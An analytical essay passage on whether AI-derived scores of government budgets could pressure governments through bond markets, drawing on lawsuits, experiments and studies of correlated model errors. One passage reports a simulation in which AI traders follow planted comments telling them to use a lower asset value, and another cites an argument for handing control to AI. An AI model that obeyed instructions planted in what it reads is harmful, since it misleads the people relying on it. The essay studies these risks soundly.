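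Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines. She and two former colleagues told Ross and Herman that managers turned down most of the requests they dared to make to extend a stay. Three people are too few to represent a workforce of thousands, but the documents support their account of the target. The documents also show that the target did not eliminate disagreement, as one group of case managers met it early in 2023 but drifted above it in the summer.

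This kind of target left employees with less discretion than Kentucky's judges had. A judge could override the recommendation repeatedly, adding only a few words each time, and no supervisor counted the overrides. At naviHealth, every extra day counted toward a running total, so a case manager who made an exception for one patient had less room to make one for the next.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

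Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

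The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the families access to documents about the algorithm's purpose and about how the company evaluated and paid its care coordinators, but did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code. The magistrate judge left open whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when its algorithm was introduced, so either or both could have caused the increase.

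Potter noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" was circulating again in September 2026. The figure comes from the families' allegation that patients won over 90% of their appeals. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure is weak evidence of the algorithm's overall accuracy. It does suggest that many refusals would have been overturned on review.

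In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families now argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review they had been promised. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence based on a doctrine that protects prices filed with a regulator. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, but the September hearing reopened several of the earlier deadlines.

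### Are doctors blamed more for rejecting AI advice?

Doctors who make their own decisions may still worry about being sued. In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose chosen dose of a cancer drug had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Following the AI and following normal practice each counted in the doctor's favour. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose got no similar protection.

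Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the penalty for disagreement more directly in 2025. They asked 1,334 adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of each case differed only in the AI's role.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
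| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist much more for disagreeing with an AI system that turned out to be right. Agreeing with one that was wrong gave little protection, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Kentucky's judges probably protected themselves from blame by following advice, whereas these radiologists mainly risked more blame by rejecting it. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which suggests that jurors punish disagreement partly because they assume the machine is rarely wrong.

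A further experiment by Bernstein's group, published in 2026, varied how the radiologist had worked before missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. About half did so when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI's result and then looked again with it. A hospital could therefore protect a doctor's freedom to disagree with the AI by having radiologists read each scan before seeing its result, although reading every scan twice takes time that AI is supposed to save.

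These experiments probably exaggerate the pressure on doctors. Participants read short summaries, without expert witnesses or discussion among jurors. Most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. Bernstein and colleagues also tested only cases in which the patient was ill. A radiologist who accepted every false alarm would send healthy people for scans and biopsies, and might be sued for that. Experiments of this kind can't show how many doctors change a diagnosis because they fear a lawsuit.

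Colleagues may instead discourage doctors from relying on AI. In another 2025 experiment, 276 clinicians rated a hypothetical doctor's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The average rating was about 5.9 for a doctor who didn't use generative AI, about 5 for one who used it only to check a decision, and 3.8 for one who relied on it as the main tool for decisions. For now, doctors can lose standing among their peers if they follow AI too readily, but may do badly in front of a jury if they ignore it. Ministers could face a similar conflict if their own officials distrusted a score that investors used.

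### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Governments have changed their laws to improve a score, even though a low score carried almost no financial penalty. From 2003 the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, published an annual report called Doing Business. It measured the time and cost of tasks such as starting a company, registering property and getting an electricity connection. Human staff compiled it from questionnaires answered by lawyers, accountants and officials. In 2005 the Bank began combining the results into a single ranking of countries.

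No rule forced investors to sell a country's bonds when it fell down the list. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, did use the figures on starting a business when choosing which countries to fund, but that gave a large country like India or Russia no reason to care about its position.

Governments still cared about their rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report, and dozens set up committees to work on their scores. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering that Russia rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. It was 28th in the final edition. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and it climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

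The political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2019) examined whether the ranking caused governments to cut red tape or whether they would have done so anyway. The Bank had collected data before it began ranking countries, so the researchers could compare governments' behaviour before and after. They found that governments responded to being publicly ranked and chose reforms with the ranking in mind. Their interviews in India suggested that politicians wanted prestige at home and also expected a better rank to attract investors. In a separate experiment, a country's rank affected how professional investors saw its prospects. Although the ranking set no price, some of its influence came from the expectation that a better rank would bring investment.

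Governments that didn't want foreign investors' approval could ignore the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and Venezuela stayed near the bottom year after year. Others found ways to improve their score without changing much else. The Bank measured conditions in a country's largest business city, or the two largest in very populous countries, so reforms in India counted only if they applied in Mumbai or Delhi. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the times recorded in Doing Business with those companies reported in the Bank's own surveys, and found almost no relationship. A government could shorten a procedure on paper and rise in the ranking while businesses waited as long as before.

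The choice of what to measure was political too. For several years a country scored better if employers could hire and fire more easily, so a government could lower its country's ranking by strengthening worker protections as its voters had asked. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected, and the Bank dropped the measure from the ranking starting with the 2011 edition. Chile's position worsened under a left-wing president and improved under a conservative one, largely because the Bank kept revising its method. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised for this in 2018, although a later review found no evidence of political manipulation in Chile's case.

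Some governments gained from changes to the data itself. In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after staff raised concerns about altered data. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that staff had changed China's figures in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was then seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The changes kept China in 78th place when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The investigators also found improper changes affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

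China apparently went to that much trouble over seven places in a table with no fixed financial consequences. The episode also exposes a gap in the five-step argument, which assumes that a government facing a bad score either accepts the penalty or changes its policy, when a powerful government may be able to change the score instead. Smaller countries had much less to offer the Bank, so they had less discretion than China under the same ranking.

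The World Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It also draws on surveys of companies, which should make reforms that exist only on paper less rewarding. It scores each topic separately and gives no overall ranking, so a president can no longer set officials a target such as 20th place.

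## When would ignoring machine advice become too expensive for a government?

Governments tried to improve their Doing Business rank even though lenders didn't charge them more for a bad one. If investors traded on an AI-derived score, a bad score would raise a government's borrowing costs. Whether the government could afford to ignore the score would depend on what it covered, how many investors followed it and how much the government owed.

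### How an AI-derived score could differ from a rating

| What an AI-derived score could do | What credit ratings do now | Effect on the cost of deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge each bill before a vote | Agencies judge a country as a whole | Raises it |
| Score the rejected option as well | Nobody publishes the rating under a different budget | Could raise or lower it |
| Change every day | Agencies review a country about every six months | Brings the penalty sooner, but can also end it sooner |
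| Register tiny differences | Agencies round to whole notches | Raises it |
| Assess goals other than repayment | Agencies assess repayment only | Lowers it, because bondholders care less |
| Compete with many rival scores | Three firms dominate | Lowers it if the rivals disagree |
| Enter the market with no rules attached | Thousands of mandates name the agencies | Lowers it |

Human economists already score bills one at a time. On 26 February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) published estimates for bills that the US House of Representatives was due to consider the following week. Congress can ignore CBO estimates, as it did when it passed the 2025 tax law. An AI-derived score of each bill would be harder to ignore only if lenders reacted to it.

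Scoring the rejected option would give the opposition a number to quote against the government in every debate. Ministers could also use the scoring to test fifty versions of a bill and find the clause that caused most of the penalty. Conservative Republicans in the House did something similar in January 2026, though their aim was to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, a legal requirement that every provision in certain budget bills affect the budget. They used an AI tool called the Byrd Bot, which looks for compliant wording, to draft parts of a $1.6 trillion plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

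Investors can already buy daily political risk scores for governments. GeoQuant, owned by Fitch Solutions, produces them using machine learning and political science, and the financial firm State Street agreed to use its indicators in research, as Lambert (2023) reported in *State Street to Provide GeoQuant Risk Indicators*. The scores cover 40 political risks in 127 countries, according to WatersTechnology's *AFTAs 2023*. S&P Global tested an index that used them to decide how much to hold in different emerging markets, and on past data it beat the ordinary index in most months. This is weak evidence that the scores predict anything, because designers of such tests know how the past turned out. The index also held shares rather than government bonds.

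*Geopolitics, Geoeconomics and Risk* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2025) deals more directly with government debt. It builds daily indicators of political sentiment and policy uncertainty from news about 42 countries, and uses them to forecast the price of insurance against a government's default. Like GeoQuant's scores, these indicators describe a country's political climate but don't estimate what a particular bill would cost.

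An off-the-shelf language model would readily score bills, but bondholders might not care about the scores. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a minister or central banker and rate policy packages from 0 to 100, and varied the packages' predicted consequences. Higher unemployment lowered the rating by about 16 points, and higher inequality or pollution by about 14. Higher public debt and inflation mattered less, lowering it by 9 and 7 points, and faster growth raised it by only 3.

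These figures are a rough guide to how much weight the model gave each factor, because they depend on the size of the changes in the experiment. High debt, for example, meant 90% of GDP instead of less than 60%, and fast growth meant an extra 2 percentage points instead of 0.5. Still, investors told Mosley that they watched deficits and inflation above all, and this model gave debt and inflation fairly little weight. An investor could get a more useful score by asking how likely the government is to repay.

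### The cost of deviation in one example

In this example with invented numbers, a government owes 100% of GDP and refinances 15% of its debt each year. It must choose between two budgets, and an AI-derived score puts the one voters prefer a notch below the other. Investors would therefore charge 50 basis points more on every new bond if the government chose it. Researchers in Lisbon associated a one-notch difference in credit ratings with about that much, but nobody has measured the figure for an AI-derived score. Voters value their preferred budget at 0.3% of GDP a year more than the alternative.

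| Year | Extra interest if all pricing follows the score (% of GDP) | Gain left for voters | Extra interest if half follows it | Gain left for voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.038 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.375 | −0.075 | 0.188 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 0.450 | −0.150 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
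| 7 and later | 0.500 | −0.200 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

The voters' option is no longer worthwhile from the fourth year, when the extra interest equals its full benefit. In an economy of €250 billion, the government eventually pays €1.25 billion a year for a benefit worth €750 million. If only half of the market's pricing follows the score, the extra yield is 25 basis points and the cost peaks at 0.25% of GDP, so the option remains worthwhile.

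The final cost as a share of GDP is the extra yield multiplied by the debt ratio. With debt of 60% of GDP, the full 50 basis points would cost 0.3% of GDP, exactly what the voters' option is worth. With debt of 150%, even half the penalty would eventually cost 0.375%, so the government could not justify that option on these terms.

A minister who expects to leave office after four years might choose it anyway. Over those years the gains exceed the extra interest by 0.45% of GDP in total, and the running total turns negative only in the eighth year. A steady penalty of this size therefore does little to restrain politicians who think only as far ahead as the next election. They would give way sooner if yields jumped within days, as in Britain in 2022, or if investors began to doubt that the government would repay at all.

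The example also attributes the whole penalty to ignoring the machine. If the voters' budget weakens public finances, investors would have charged something extra even without a score. If that extra charge were 30 basis points, the score would add only 20, or 0.2% of GDP in the long run, and the other 0.3% would be the ordinary cost of the policy.

One notch is a large change for a single decision. A minor bill might lower the score by a fiftieth of a notch, which on the same assumptions adds one basis point and eventually costs €25 million a year. Rating agencies don't change a grade for something that small, but with a more precise score, fifty such bills would cost as much as the disputed budget. Governments could therefore face higher borrowing costs for choices that don't affect those costs now. That assumes the system can measure such small differences reliably. If its answer moved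 by a tenth of a notch each time someone reworded the question, investors would have little reason to trade on a change of a fiftieth.

### When a forecast helps to make itself true

A self-fulfilling downgrade changes the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls any forecast that does this performative, and examines what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its own forecasts have changed.

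Suppose, again with invented numbers, that countries of a certain kind have a 2% chance of default if investors expect no defaults. Each percentage point in a model's forecast adds half a point to the true risk, because investors charge more. A model trained on past data forecasts 2%, and the default rate rises to 3%. Its developers retrain it on the new data, it forecasts 3%, and the rate rises to 3.5%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 4%, which produces a default rate of 4%.

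Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on its forecasts. A stable model θ* satisfies this condition:

> θ* = the settings with the smallest average error on data from D(θ*)

Every alternative model is judged on data that the current model helped to create, so stability cannot show that a score is right about the underlying risk. In the example, an auditor would find that the model forecast 4% and that 4% of the countries defaulted. The forecasts caused half of those defaults, but the auditor could not tell this from the data. A later overview with a similar title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers.

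A stable model need not have the smallest possible error. Researchers often measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The stable forecast of 4% has an average error of 0.038. A model that always forecast 0% would be falsely reassuring, but its average error would be lower, at 0.020, because only 2% of the countries would then default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which a stable model can be worse than the best model by any amount, and another in which retraining leads to the largest possible error.

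In the example, retraining settles on a stable forecast because each point added to the forecast raises the risk by less than a point. If it raised the risk by more than a point, every round of retraining would push the forecast higher until default was certain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining also settles in more general cases if small changes to the model have only limited effects on the data and the error measure is well behaved.

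Credit ratings can have the same problem. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, modelled a company whose interest payments depend on its rating and an agency that cares only about accuracy. As with the lenders' expectations in Calvo's model, harsh and lenient ratings can each prove accurate, so an agency with an accurate record could still be doing serious damage. In Manso's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the value of the company's assets under harsh ratings and close to zero under lenient ones.

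*Sovereign Ratings* (2018), a working paper from the Eurozone's rescue fund, tested 29 factors that might explain the judgement a rating committee adds. Government bond yields were among the four that explained it best. An AI system that learned from yields in the same way could create another feedback loop, of the kind Url found between ratings and spreads.

If governments always choose the budget with the better score, nobody finds out what the other budget would have done. A few governments might choose the lower-scoring budget and provide some evidence, but they would also pay more to borrow. Those borrowing costs would make the policy look worse than it was, and training a system on the results would reinforce its original scores.

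### Would several models give several opinions?

A government with a bad score from one model might hope for a better one from another, but many people may rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call "algorithmic monoculture." *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can do harm even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

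In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a shared, more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human rankings, the second firm's favourite is often a different applicant who is still available. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither used it.

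This result does not carry over neatly to bonds, because any number of funds can buy Italian bonds, whereas two firms cannot hire the same person. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds an upper limit on the loss in one such market and concludes that the risk there is not grave. For a government, the greater danger is a mistake that many investors share. When funds make separate mistakes, those that are too pessimistic can sell to those that are too optimistic, and the price may end up about right, but sellers will struggle to find buyers if all the funds rely on the same mistaken score.

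Using models from different companies only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%.

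A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group of models is worth:

> independent opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that classified the same texts, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while we would expect fewer than one such case if their errors were independent.

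Some measures of correlation exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because all the forecasts are compared with the same outcomes, even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors. If two people wrote down random percentages from 0 to 100 for events with even odds, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

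Studies also find that AI models share leanings on economic questions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on 878 questions about economic effects where supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different answers. The correct answers came from published research. On average, the models were right 70% of the time when the research supported the interventionist expectation and 60% when it supported the free-market one. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 points. Seventeen of the 20 models leaned towards intervention, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards free markets.

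Part of the gap may come from sensible guessing, since the interventionist answer was correct in 58% of the cases. If the rest is a real bias, most of these models would tend to overrate welfare programmes, whereas credit agencies give lower ratings to countries with generous entitlements. Replacing the agencies with language models could therefore change which governments receive lower ratings.

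### Do shared opinions reach investors?

Spiro also tested whether AI models had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT launched. The test found no clear sign that they had, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models at the time, so they had little reason to copy them.

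Financial analysts may be easier to influence. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) asked ten models about companies' environmental and social records, using surveys that researchers had already given to investors. The models valued good records more highly than the investors did, and their answers varied much less. For instance, the investors' forecasts of long-term returns typically differed from the average by four or five percentage points, while the models' forecasts differed by less than one.

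Li and Yu then used a program that detects AI-written text to examine over 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024. After analysts began using AI, they became more optimistic about companies with good environmental and social records. Comparing the same analysts before and after gives stronger evidence than comparing users with non-users, but an analyst who was becoming more interested in the environment might have started using AI at the same time.

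A little evidence also comes from trading. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research showing that orders for companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, possibly because investors relied on the same models. Nobody has shown that the same happens with government bonds.

AI traders may be less prone to simple imitation than people. In a classic herding experiment, each participant gets a private clue and can also see what earlier participants chose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee repeated it with AI models in 2025. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings in the material they read. A model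 could therefore ignore what other traders do and still repeat a rating from Moody's. Models with similar training could also make the same mistake without copying anyone.

### How far competing models can disagree

AI models sometimes rate the same government differently. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom with those of human experts. Five of the six rated their home country more generously than other countries, while the French model Mistral rated France more harshly. Chinese models rated China favourably, but Google's Gemini rated it harshly. Governance has the largest weight in Fitch's model, so differences like these could produce quite different credit scores.

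Chupilkin also found that five models scored the same set of spending packages differently, with averages ranging from 49 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 64 for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models differed less in what affected their scores, and in all five, higher unemployment lowered the score more than any other change did. Investors who compared two budgets with different models could therefore get different scores for both budgets and still prefer the same one.

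Disagreement between models helps a government only if the orders that reach the market reflect it. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated a market with 15 AI traders, five from each of three families of small models, and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When a notice of layoffs included explanations as well as facts, the Mistral traders' share of the orders rose from 18% to 57%, and the traders as a group switched from selling to buying. In another case, the wording changed which models traded, but their orders largely cancelled out.

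Government announcements could have similar effects. A finance ministry might word its budget to suit the models that investors use, and opposition parties would probably do the same with their criticism. In six further tests, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts reduced net buying every time. Commentary that looks balanced to a human reader might therefore raise a government's borrowing costs. The tests used small models trading imaginary shares, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the bond market.

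More scores would not necessarily make borrowing cheaper. In Manso's model, the effect of competition between agencies depends on which grade lenders use. If they set interest by the highest grade, the lenient outcome prevails, and if they use the lowest, the harsh one does. Using an average can lead to immediate default. The ECB uses a government's best rating. Under a similar rule for AI-derived scores, each new model could raise the score that counts for a government, while under a rule based on the worst score, it could lower it.

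Disagreement itself can also worry investors. *Credit Agencies Disagreement on Sovereign Debt Levels* finds that countries tend to have more downgrades and higher bond yields when agencies' figures for their government debt differ more widely. This does not prove that disagreement raises yields, because governments with messy accounts may be riskier borrowers anyway.

### Betting against a bad score

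Investors who think a score is wrong have a reason to trade against it. If a bad score raises the yield on a ten-year, €1,000 bond from 3% to 3.5%, its price falls to about €958. An investor who buys at that price will make about €42, on top of the interest, if the yield soon returns to 3%. Such purchases push the yield back down, which is one way only half of the market's pricing might end up following the score.

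The bet can easily lose money before it pays off. If more funds adopt the score and the yield rises to 4%, the bond's price falls to €919. An investor who bought it with borrowed money might then have to sell at a loss, even if the score was wrong. Big funds with patient clients can wait longer, but many have to explain poor results every quarter.

An investor also cannot profit from knowing that a forecast caused the risk it reported. In the default example, the risk is 2% without the forecast and 4% with it. Someone who knows this still faces a 4% risk as long as everyone else believes the forecast. Only a central bank or enough buyers acting together could bring the risk back down. Competition between investors is therefore better at correcting a score that is wrong than one that became true because investors believed it.

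Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when every AI trader receives the same misleading information in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They began with seven models and 64 trading scenarios. The more capable two models were, the more similarly they traded after accounting for how each responded to a mispriced asset. Averaging any number of these models would have removed only about half of the variation that those responses didn't explain.

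Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced people trading at random. When the AI traders had accurate information about an asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. In another version, every AI trader read comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to use a lower value, so the test partly measured how well they followed instructions. Unlike a real bond market, the simulation had no informed investors who could profit from the mistake, so the result is best read as a warning about a market in which almost everyone relies on similar models.

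### Answering with a government's own model

A finance ministry could also run its own models and publish the results. Under Fitch's rules, a government can appeal a rating only if it has new and relevant information. With an AI-derived score, the ministry might be able to run the same bill through the same system, change one assumption at a time and show investors where the penalty came from. If the penalty disappeared when the ministry corrected a wrong figure for pension costs, lenders would have a good reason to give the penalty less weight.

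This would work less well if the score came from a bank's private system, since the ministry might not know it existed. Investors would also suspect a government of choosing the model that gave it the best score, and that suspicion would be more reasonable because models tend to score their home countries favorably. A ministry would be more convincing if it chose its model before writing the budget and published bad results as well as good ones.

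Smaller and poorer governments might gain the most, because they have few economists to challenge a rating agency's analysis and can now get a detailed second opinion cheaply from an AI model. They would still need someone who could tell when that opinion was wrong. If a government used the same model as its lenders, it could get the same mistaken answer and take it as confirmation.

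## Would this be a loss of human control, or only good advice being followed?

A government that agrees with an AI-derived score and one that can't afford to reject it may adopt the same budget. The first has taken advice, but whether the second has lost control depends on why rejecting the score costs so much, who gains from the penalty, and whether anyone could later undo the arrangement.

### The case for calling it advice

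Market discipline can protect people who don't yet have a vote. In the example of the disputed budget, a minister who planned to leave after four years could gain from an option that cost the country more in the long run. Later taxpayers would bear that loss, and they can't object in advance. Lenders who expect repayment in ten years care about the country's finances over that whole period, so the yield they demand gives ministers a reason to consider the later years now.

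Governments also choose to borrow. Lenders are free to change their terms, and a parliament that dislikes the new terms can raise taxes instead. The EU's member states built market pressure into their treaties. *Markets as an Accountability Mechanism in EU Economic Governance* explains that before the crisis, governments had to meet their financing needs without help from a central bank. Voters who support such a rule exercise control over their future governments, much as they do when they support an independent central bank.

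An accurate score could also give voters information they can't easily get themselves. Most people want more jobs and lower prices but don't know which of two budgets will deliver them. If an AI system can predict this, and the government follows its advice, voters get more of what they voted for. They still choose the goals, and the AI works out how to reach them. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, takes this argument furthest. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an AI that reliably served their interests could be a "grave mistake".

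The argument about wasteful governments assumes that markets notice waste and that governments respond by wasting less. Rommerskirchen (2015) defines market discipline as both together, and observed that many studies had tested whether markets notice but few had tested whether governments respond. Eurozone investors did badly even at noticing, since debt hardly affected spreads before 2008 and then affected them sharply. Market discipline can also restrain a government that isn't wasteful. A careful finance minister who fears that investors will mistake the country for a reckless one may cut more than its finances require, just to show that it isn't.

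### An accurate score still has a purpose

It is hard to keep human goals separate from machine methods once investors use a score to price debt. Suppose one budget lowers the chance of default from 2% to 1%, while another leaves it at 2% but lifts 100,000 children out of poverty. A score of default risk would correctly rank the first budget higher, but voters who believe every figure may still prefer the second. They object to what the score measures, so making it more accurate wouldn't resolve their objection.

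If the score were only advice, the minister could compare the default forecast with a poverty forecast and choose which goal to put first. A financial penalty for ignoring the score gives the minister a reason to put avoiding default first. Combining both goals in one score doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give poverty and debt. When Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to rate policies, unemployment affected the ratings more than debt did, and no electorate had chosen those weights.

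The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes two conditions for legitimate use of AI in a democracy. Decisions must stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest. An AI-derived score could meet the first condition but fail the second. Everyone would know which minister signed the budget, but if several funds' private systems had made the alternative too expensive, nobody outside those funds could examine or dispute the reasons.

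### Streeck's citizens and creditors

The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck thinks indebted democracies have already gone a long way towards putting lenders' goals first. His paper *The Rise of the European Consolidation State* (2015) describes such a state as having two peoples to satisfy.

| | Citizens | Creditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of their claim | Civil rights | Contracts |
| When they decide | At elections, every few years | At bond auctions, all the time |
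| How they show approval | Public opinion | Interest rates |
| What the state needs from them | Loyalty | Confidence |
| What they want from the state | Public services | Debt payments |

Streeck calls a country a "consolidation state" when it has firmly given priority to the second people. Such a state can go on borrowing, but it has to convince lenders that it will pay them before it meets any other obligation. It usually does this by making spending easy to cut and hard to increase. He also shows why ministers care so much about interest. If a government owes 100% of GDP and spends 40% of GDP a year, a rise of two percentage points in its average interest rate adds 5% to its spending.

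Economists of the "public choice" school reply that lenders are only restraining politicians who buy votes with borrowed money. Streeck answers that debt grew while ordinary voters were losing power. Turnout in 22 rich countries fell from a peak of 84% in the 1960s to 73% in 2000–2011, according to Public Seminar's *The Politics of Public Debt* (2014), and union membership fell too. He blames a shortage of tax revenue. Tax receipts kept up with spending until the mid-1970s, began to stagnate by the mid-1980s, and by 2007 were no higher as a share of GDP than in 1995. Governments borrowed the difference, often from the same well-off people whose taxes they had cut, and paid them interest.

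The public choice account could still be right despite the turnout figures, because politicians may have overspent on the people who still voted, especially pensioners. But the figures make it harder to blame debt on an excess of democracy. If tax cuts caused much of the debt, a score that penalised only spending would miss that cause.

Other critics of market discipline think Streeck concedes too much to the markets. Tax Research UK's *Bond markets do not rule* (2025), a polemical blog post, argues that governments create the bonds investors need as a safe place for their savings, so deferring to bond dealers gives them "a veto over democracy". This describes the United States reasonably well, since everyone needs to hold its bonds. It applies much less to Kenya, and even in Britain, investors who needed gilts still sold them in 2022. Social Europe's *Time to expose the powerful actors behind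 market discipline* denies that a general conflict between citizens and markets caused the Eurozone crisis, and argues that the euro area created the crisis itself and can remove its causes.

The evidence from individual countries supports a weaker version of Streeck's claim. Creditors come first when repayment is in doubt, as Greece found. When repayment looks safe, voters keep a great deal of choice. France, for example, could suspend a pension reform at almost no extra cost. Many people are both voters and creditors, because pension funds hold government bonds, but future pensioners have no say in a fund manager's decision to sell. An AI-derived score that priced each bill separately would give creditors influence over not only the size of the deficit but also the details of policy, where voters have so far had most of their freedom.

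### RAND's model of who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to provide a way to measure how much say people have lost, which Streeck's account lacks. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

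Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can change these coalitions. It can replace people who used to take part in decisions, join the group that decides, or control the agenda by shaping which options people see.

A budget committee that decides by majority vote shows how the measures work.

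| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Humans only | AI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five people | 10 groups of three | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after AI replaces the work of two members and their seats go | 3 groups of two | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 groups of three | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 groups of three | 0 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from a list that an AI system wrote | 10 groups of three | 10 | 0 |

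With two AI members, the three people can still pass a budget on their own, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people can't pass anything without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can pass a budget without them. The last committee has the same numbers as the first. If the AI system listed only two of ten budgets, no majority could choose any of the other eight, and counting votes wouldn't reveal this. An auditor would have to ask which members could put an excluded budget back on the list.

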